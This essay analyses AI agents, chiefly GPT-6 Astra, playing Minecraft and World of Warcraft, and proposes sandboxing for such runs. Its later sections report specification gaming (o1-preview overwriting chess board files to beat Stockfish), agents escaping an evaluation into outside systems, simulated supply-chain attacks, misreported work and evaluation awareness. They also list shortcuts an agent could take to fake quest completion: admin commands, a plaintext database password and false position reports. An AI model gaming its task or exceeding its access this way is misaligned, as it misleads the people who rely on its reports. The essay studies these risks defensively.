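Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, had GPT-6 Astra play Minecraft for 141 hours, about 210 times as long as the orc run. The model had to play as a person does, by looking at the screen and controlling the game's interface. Infobae's *GPT-6 Astra supera a otras IA en Minecraft* (2026) reports that it built a semi-automatic farm for killing blazes, fiery monsters from a second dimension, and hunted endermen for their pearls. A player needs rods from the blazes and pearls from the endermen to find and open the way to the dragon.

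Astra then lost nearly everything when a Creeper, a monster that explodes, destroyed its bed and a nearby chest holding its most valuable items. The bed had been its respawn point. The model discovered the loss only later, according to Vals AI's log, which Tom's Hardware quotes in *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes*. It then did little except grow potatoes for several hours.

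Tom's Hardware describes the model as apparently sad, but Infobae notes that the behaviour doesn't demonstrate any emotion. The potatoes also have an ordinary explanation, since a player who has lost everything needs food and farming is a sensible way to get it. The model's mistake was to keep farming for hours after more food had stopped helping it make progress toward the dragon, which resembles a script that keeps killing scorpids after its bags are full.

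Astra still got further in the test than any other AI system had in Vals AI's series, though at one point it mistook some sugar cane for a Creeper. The orc's agent didn't use a picture, so it couldn't misidentify a creature this way as long as its script read the server's messages correctly.

Comparing this with the valley suggests that 40 minutes is too short to expose GPT-6 Astra's most interesting weakness, because the orc never had much to lose and never had to rebuild a plan after losing hours of work.

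### Level 80 alone

The developer next wants to know whether a single agent can reach level 80 completely on its own. In version 3.3.5a, a character needs 4,800 experience points to get from level 1 to level 5, and 1,670,800 to get from level 79 to level 80. Later quests give far more points, roughly 20,000 each near the end, but that last level still takes around 80 of them.

Leveling to 80 is more forgiving than Minecraft in one way. A character that dies keeps its experience and equipment, which the server stores, so no single accident can send an agent back to level 1. Most quests are also optional. The prompt for the valley required all of them, but an agent leveling to 80 can drop a quest it can't work out and do another. It could even skip quests and kill creatures for weeks, as old bots did.

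New problems would keep turning up, though. To reach the continent of Northrend for the last ten levels, an orc normally takes a zeppelin. A character on a zeppelin reports its position relative to the moving ship, which the agent never had to handle in the valley. The agent would also have to choose talents, replace its equipment dozens of times and notice when a zone had become too easy to stay in. The potatoes are a warning about that last task, because a character that kills weak creatures always looks busy. A simple check on experience points per hour would catch this problem.

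All of this looks within reach of current models. The Gemini team kept a plan going for more than a day, and levelling mostly requires doing the same for longer, with milder consequences for mistakes. The developer should report how often a human restarted or repaired anything, because the absence of human help will be the hardest part of "completely on its own" to verify over 70 hours or more.

### A group in Icecrown Citadel

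The end goal is much harder. The developer wants to fill a server with AI agents and "see if they can clear Icecrown Citadel on heroic difficulty", according to Tom's Hardware. Icecrown Citadel is the main raid of the Wrath of the Lich King expansion, with twelve encounters for a group of 10 or 25 players. On heroic difficulty, the enemies hit harder and have extra abilities, and one player's mistake can kill the whole group.

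*AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar but easier test. It puts teams of 3 to 20 agents into an online role-playing game and gives them 100 tasks that need several characters. In one, a leader directs lumberjacks in a forest and miners in the mountains, and a crafter turns their materials into a pickaxe. The agents can't see one another's observations or reasoning, so they have to coordinate by chat. Each agent has 13 high-level tools. With a single call to the attack tool, its character walks to the target, fights it and collects the loot.

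The best of the four main models, Gemini 3 Flash, completed 52% of the tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 managed 45%, GPT-5 Mini 36% and DeepSeek R1-70B 20%. The results for Gemini 3 Flash under other conditions are more informative:

| Condition | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Random actions | 5.7% |
| Team with a human-written plan but no chat | 17.6% |
| Team without a plan or chat | 22.9% |
| One agent with every role and item | 28.6% |
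| Ordinary team with chat | 52.0% |
| Team in which one agent sees all messages and coordinates | 60.0% |

Most of these percentages match fractions of 35, so they probably come from a smaller set of tasks on which the ordinary team scored 54.3%. The differences are large enough to be meaningful even with so few tasks. A fixed plan without chat didn't help and may have hurt, because agents waited for teammates who had fallen behind and couldn't find out why. A raid would have the same problem if a healer died and the others kept fighting as if healing were coming.

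The success rates themselves are a poor forecast because Shu and colleagues tested small and older models, not GPT-6 Astra. The Gemini 4 Argon team has since coordinated for 27 hours with just 229 chat messages, sharing notes on dangers and recovering one another's belongings. When one agent drowned carrying all twelve items the team needed to reach the dragon, it and a teammate each sent a third agent the exact location and the minute at which the items would vanish. The third agent collected them with two and a half minutes to spare.

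A raid allows much less time than that. AgentWorld waits for each agent to take its turn, but Icecrown's last boss, the Lich King, takes only two seconds to cast a spell that leaves a dark pool under a random player. The pool grows every time it hurts somebody, so everyone nearby has to leave immediately. A model that needs five seconds to answer is too slow to react. A script that reads the server's messages five times a second would start moving its character well before most humans could, and the same script could control all 25 characters.

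The hard part would be finding the right rules for twelve encounters and getting every agent to follow the same version. The nearest precedent is the Gemini team's fight with the dragon, which killed its members 69 times. The team wrote down rules between attempts and eventually won, which is encouraging, but the dragon is one boss on Easy. Playerbots are a useful benchmark because their code already includes hand-written tactics for Icecrown's bosses. A team of models would have to work out its own tactics without copying those.

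Cost may determine how much of this happens. The Gemini team's run comes to about $5 per player per hour at introductory prices, and the Portal run to about $24. At those rates, four hours in Icecrown with 25 agents would cost roughly $500 to $2,400. Keeping 500 agents online, StygianCore's default starting number, would cost roughly $2,400 to $12,000 an hour.

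## Server files, map bugs and the missing sandbox

The prompt was to complete every quest in the starting zone, with no rules about how. Human players follow some rules without being told. Most would think it's fine to look up a quest on a website, but would know that using an administrator's command to finish it isn't playing. It is less clear whether walking through a wall is acceptable.

The agent's possible shortcuts differ in how they affect the game. Reading the quest files changes nothing in it. Running through a gap in the map changes the orc's position, and the server treats this as ordinary movement. Modifying the running server changes the game's rules or content, for example by cutting the number of boars a quest requires from eight to one. The agent read the files and went through a few walls, but nobody has reported that it modified the server.

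### The developer's line

The developer describes reading the files as "arguably similar to how a human might spend hours on Wowhead", but says the agent would have crossed the line if it had gained admin access to the server and altered it. This was possible because the run had no sandbox (a closed environment that limits which files, programs and networks an agent can reach). The developer plans to build one. The main press accounts leave out the remarks about admin access and the sandbox.

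The objection to the Wowhead comparison is that players read a fan site's copy of the data, whereas the agent read internal data. *GPT-6 Astra прошел стартовую зону World of Warcraft* notes that ordinary players don't have this internal data.

That is true of Blizzard's servers, but much less so of this one, because AzerothCore's quest files are public. Blizzard has never published its server database, so hobbyists reconstructed it, largely from recorded network traffic. For someone playing on Blizzard's servers, these files would be another unofficial guide with its own mistakes, but they are authoritative on a server that loads them.

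The agent also had something close to permission to read the list of quests, since the workspace instructions offered it AzerothCore's source code. It would be odd to allow one and object to the other.

Still, reading can be cheating even when it changes nothing, as when a poker player sees the other hands. But the valley has no opponent with a hidden hand, and most of what the agent needed from the files also appears in ordinary quest guides, so the Wowhead comparison is fairly good. It would be weaker if the agent had also read the live database, which could show things that no guide contains, such as when a particular dead creature will return.

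The objection does mean that the run can't show how well the agent explores, since it could look up every quest giver instead. The developer could test its exploration by repeating the run without the quest files.

### The wording and the purpose of the prompt

The developer didn't write down the prompt's purpose, but evidently wanted to see whether the agent could play through the zone. According to Tom's Hardware, the developer chose World of Warcraft for its mix of long-term strategy and short-term tactics, and the project describes agent-wow as a client for AI "players".

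| Shortcut | In this run | Meets the wording? | Meets the purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading quest files | Yes | Yes | Yes, except for exploration |
| Running through a gap in the map | In a few places | Yes | Mostly |
| Reporting a false position, to jump across the valley | Not reported | Yes | No |
| Using an administrator's command to fill in a quest's objectives | Not reported | Arguably | No |
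| Reducing the number of kills a quest requires | Not reported | Yes | No |
| Marking quests as finished in the database | Not reported | Arguably | No |

The server rarely checks reported positions, so the agent could have moved the orc from the Den to the cave with a single message reporting a false position, without admin access or changes to the server. The developer's rule would allow this, even though it would remove most of the walking from the game. A better rule would also forbid movements that an ordinary character can't make.

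The last row is only "arguably" within the wording because "complete" could mean either doing the quests or having the server list them as completed. The server would list every quest as completed even though the orc had never killed a boar. An agent that defined success by the server's record could defend this result, and a reader who checked only that record would be misled.

### Whether the wall was specification gaming

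Specification gaming is when a system meets the letter of a goal in a way that defeats its intent. In a well-known example from 2016, OpenAI trained an agent to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gave points for hitting targets along the course, so the agent learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly. It scored higher than human players on average without finishing the race.

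The boat gamed its specification without knowing that it was supposed to race, so specification gaming doesn't require knowledge or bad intent. 克雷西's view that Astra neither knew nor cared about the bug therefore doesn't rule out specification gaming. The better test is whether the shortcut defeated the purpose of the task.

The available evidence suggests that the gaps in the map saved the orc little time. It still had to fight the creatures, collect the items and return to the quest givers. The earlier estimate for a player who knows the valley included about 8 minutes of running, so even if the gaps shortened the total distance by a tenth, they saved less than a minute. The wall incident appears to have been a fault in the map that the route finder passed on.

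The location of the walls could change this. If one stood between the cave entrance and Yarrog Baneshadow, the orc may have skipped many of the fights that make the last quest difficult. That would be specification gaming whether or not the model knew about the wall. None of the accounts gives their locations, though the video may show them.

What the model knew affects how far a developer can trust it. Repairing a bad map will stop an agent that was only following it from walking through walls, but an agent that looks for gaps will probably look for others.

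Speedrunners, who compete to finish games as fast as possible, often handle the fairness problem by ranking runs with and without glitches separately, and players say which kind theirs is. Under that system, the orc's run would be ranked with the glitched runs, and nobody would need to call it cheating.

### What models did when they couldn't win

The valley was easy enough that the agent had little reason to cheat. In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* (2025), Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues at Palisade Research tested a situation where cheating was much more tempting. They gave language models a command line and a script for making chess moves, and told them to win against Stockfish, a chess program that easily beats every human. The models had no realistic chance of winning by normal play.

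OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model from 2024, tried to cheat in 45 of 122 games, or 37%, and won seven games that way. Its methods included overwriting the file that stored the position of the pieces so that Stockfish was losing, and running a second copy of Stockfish to supply moves. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which didn't reason at length before acting, tried to cheat only after the researchers had told them that normal play wouldn't work.

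Overwriting the board in chess is like editing the orc's quests in the server's database. Both prompts named a goal and left the means open. Both setups also gave the model a general command line, which can be used to write a route finder or to edit a file the model should leave alone.

The study doesn't show that GPT-6 Astra would do the same, because o1-preview is about two years older and OpenAI has since worked on this problem. But it does suggest there is more reason to worry when agents keep losing. An agent in the valley can succeed by killing boars, while a group of agents that has lost to the same boss in Icecrown Citadel forty times will be in a position more like o1-preview's.

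### OpenAI's scope test

A commenter on the Tom's Hardware article sarcastically praised the model for finishing the zone without taking a break to hack into a company or a government. The joke refers to real incidents. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation while trying to complete their assignment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI's agents also broke into Australia's public health insurance system and a German coding forum.

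OpenAI then built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised scope. The test appears in the results as a "honeypot" version (a decoy that invites an attack) of a hacking benchmark. The paper *ExploitGym* (2026) introduced the benchmark. In its ordinary tasks, the agent gets a program with a known security flaw and an input that triggers the flaw, and has to turn this into a working exploit that runs code without permission.

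OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases, and that GPT-6 Astra did so in 0%. In another test, Codex's automatic reviewer blocked an action the model needed. Astra never tried to get around the block, even when OpenAI had deliberately made the reviewer easy to evade and the task was impossible otherwise.

These good results make it less likely that the orc's agent secretly tried to break into the server. But in those tests someone had set a limit, either by naming a target or by refusing an action, and the Warcraft prompt included no limit. A model could respect every stated boundary and still reasonably conclude that it was allowed to edit a quest on the user's private server.

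A model that passes n independent trials without failing could still have a true failure rate as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. That is 3% after 100 trials and 0.3% after 1,000. OpenAI's results table gives the percentage without the number of trials.

The failure rate also depends on the test. On a set of computer tasks that OpenAI selected to provoke misbehaviour, Astra failed 2.4% of the time, compared with 22.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* criticises the launch announcement for leaving out less flattering results from independent testers. In those tests, Astra created fake identities and attempted simulated supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker slips malicious code into software that other people rely on. Socket sells protection against such attacks, but the findings it cites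 come from OpenAI's safety report.

That report, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), makes more cautious claims than the announcement. Six days after publication, OpenAI added a warning that a lack of observed failures doesn't show the model is reliable across settings. It also cites evaluation awareness as a limitation, since a model that suspects a test may behave better than usual. Playing an orc in a video game probably seems less like a safety test than a hacking exercise does, so good behaviour in the exercise may not carry over to the game.

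The hobby run had one protection the developer didn't have to build. OpenAI monitors all outside use of Astra in which the model operates tools, and its classifiers can stop actions that appear unauthorised. They might have caught an attempt to reach somebody else's computer, but they probably wouldn't have stopped the agent from giving its own orc a finished quest, because the server was the developer's and no instruction forbade it.

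### The model that OpenAI held back

GPT-6.1 Astra, the intended successor, did worse at staying within its limits. OpenAI had planned to release it in October 2026 but announced in late September that it wouldn't. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and on how it reported its work to the user. The press reports trace back to the Wall Street Journal.

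GPT-6.1 Astra's faults aren't evidence against GPT-6 Astra, the model that played the orc, but they do show that a good score on scope doesn't automatically carry over to the next version. Digital Trends reports that the newer model had become better at finishing tasks instead of stopping early, and that Jain finds it difficult to balance this against staying within scope. An agent on its way to level 80 needs this balance, because it should keep trying new ways to reach a quest giver without editing the database.

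A developer who asks an agent how it finished a quest is relying on the agent's honesty, so the server should also keep a log that the agent can't change.

### What a sandbox would separate

Taking over this server may not have required hacking. *AzerothCore Debian 12 Install Guide* has the user create a game master (administrator) account during installation. The command `account set gmlevel USERNAME 3 -1` gives the account the highest ordinary level of control. The account can then run commands through the game's chat, such as `.quest complete 788`, which completes the objectives of Cutting Teeth, the boar quest. The Lab has buttons for similar powers, so a server's owner can teleport anywhere or mail themselves any item.

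If the developer logged the agent in with an account like this, the agent could have finished the boar quest's objectives with one chat message. Reports of the run don't mention the account's access level. An agent that can read every file on the machine could also get into the database, because AzerothCore stores the database password as plain text in a configuration file.

A sandbox for this setup would give the agent one set of things and keep another set out of reach:

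| Part | Within reach | Out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| The client's connection | The login server and the world server, with an ordinary player's account | The database's network port and any remote administration port |
| Readable data | Read-only copies of the quest files and navigation mesh | The live database and the configuration files with passwords |
| The server's controls | Nothing | The console, the server program and the database |

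The simplest way to do this would be to run the server on a second computer or in a virtual machine, and the agent in a container (an isolated part of a system with its own files). By default, AzerothCore uses port 3724 for login and 8085 for the game, so the agent's programs would need only those two. Codex would need a separate connection to OpenAI's model. The limits would also have to work in practice. In one of the incidents Digital Trends describes, an agent got through a gap in OpenAI's own network restrictions.

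The copies matter because agents often edit files in their working folder. If that folder contains the SQL files the server uses to update its database, an edit could change the game the next time the server starts, while an edit to a copy would have no effect on the game.

Separating the data also allows better experiments. The developer could give one agent the quest files, a second agent saved pages from a fan site, and a third neither, then compare their times to test the argument about Wowhead. All three would need to work without general internet access, or the third agent could download the files.

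The developer can also check for tampering after a run by comparing copies of the quest tables from before and after. Normal play updates the orc's record but doesn't change the quest definitions, so the copies should be identical. This check might still be possible for the October run if the developer kept a copy from before it.

A sandbox of this kind would not have kept the orc out of the walls, because those movements went through the ordinary game connection. The server would need its own movement check. A running orc should move about 3.5 yards between reports, so a simple program could flag longer jumps, with exceptions for things like the hearthstone. But an orc running through a missing wall moves at normal speed, and a server whose collision data lacks the same wall can't detect it, so somebody would have to watch the video to catch it.
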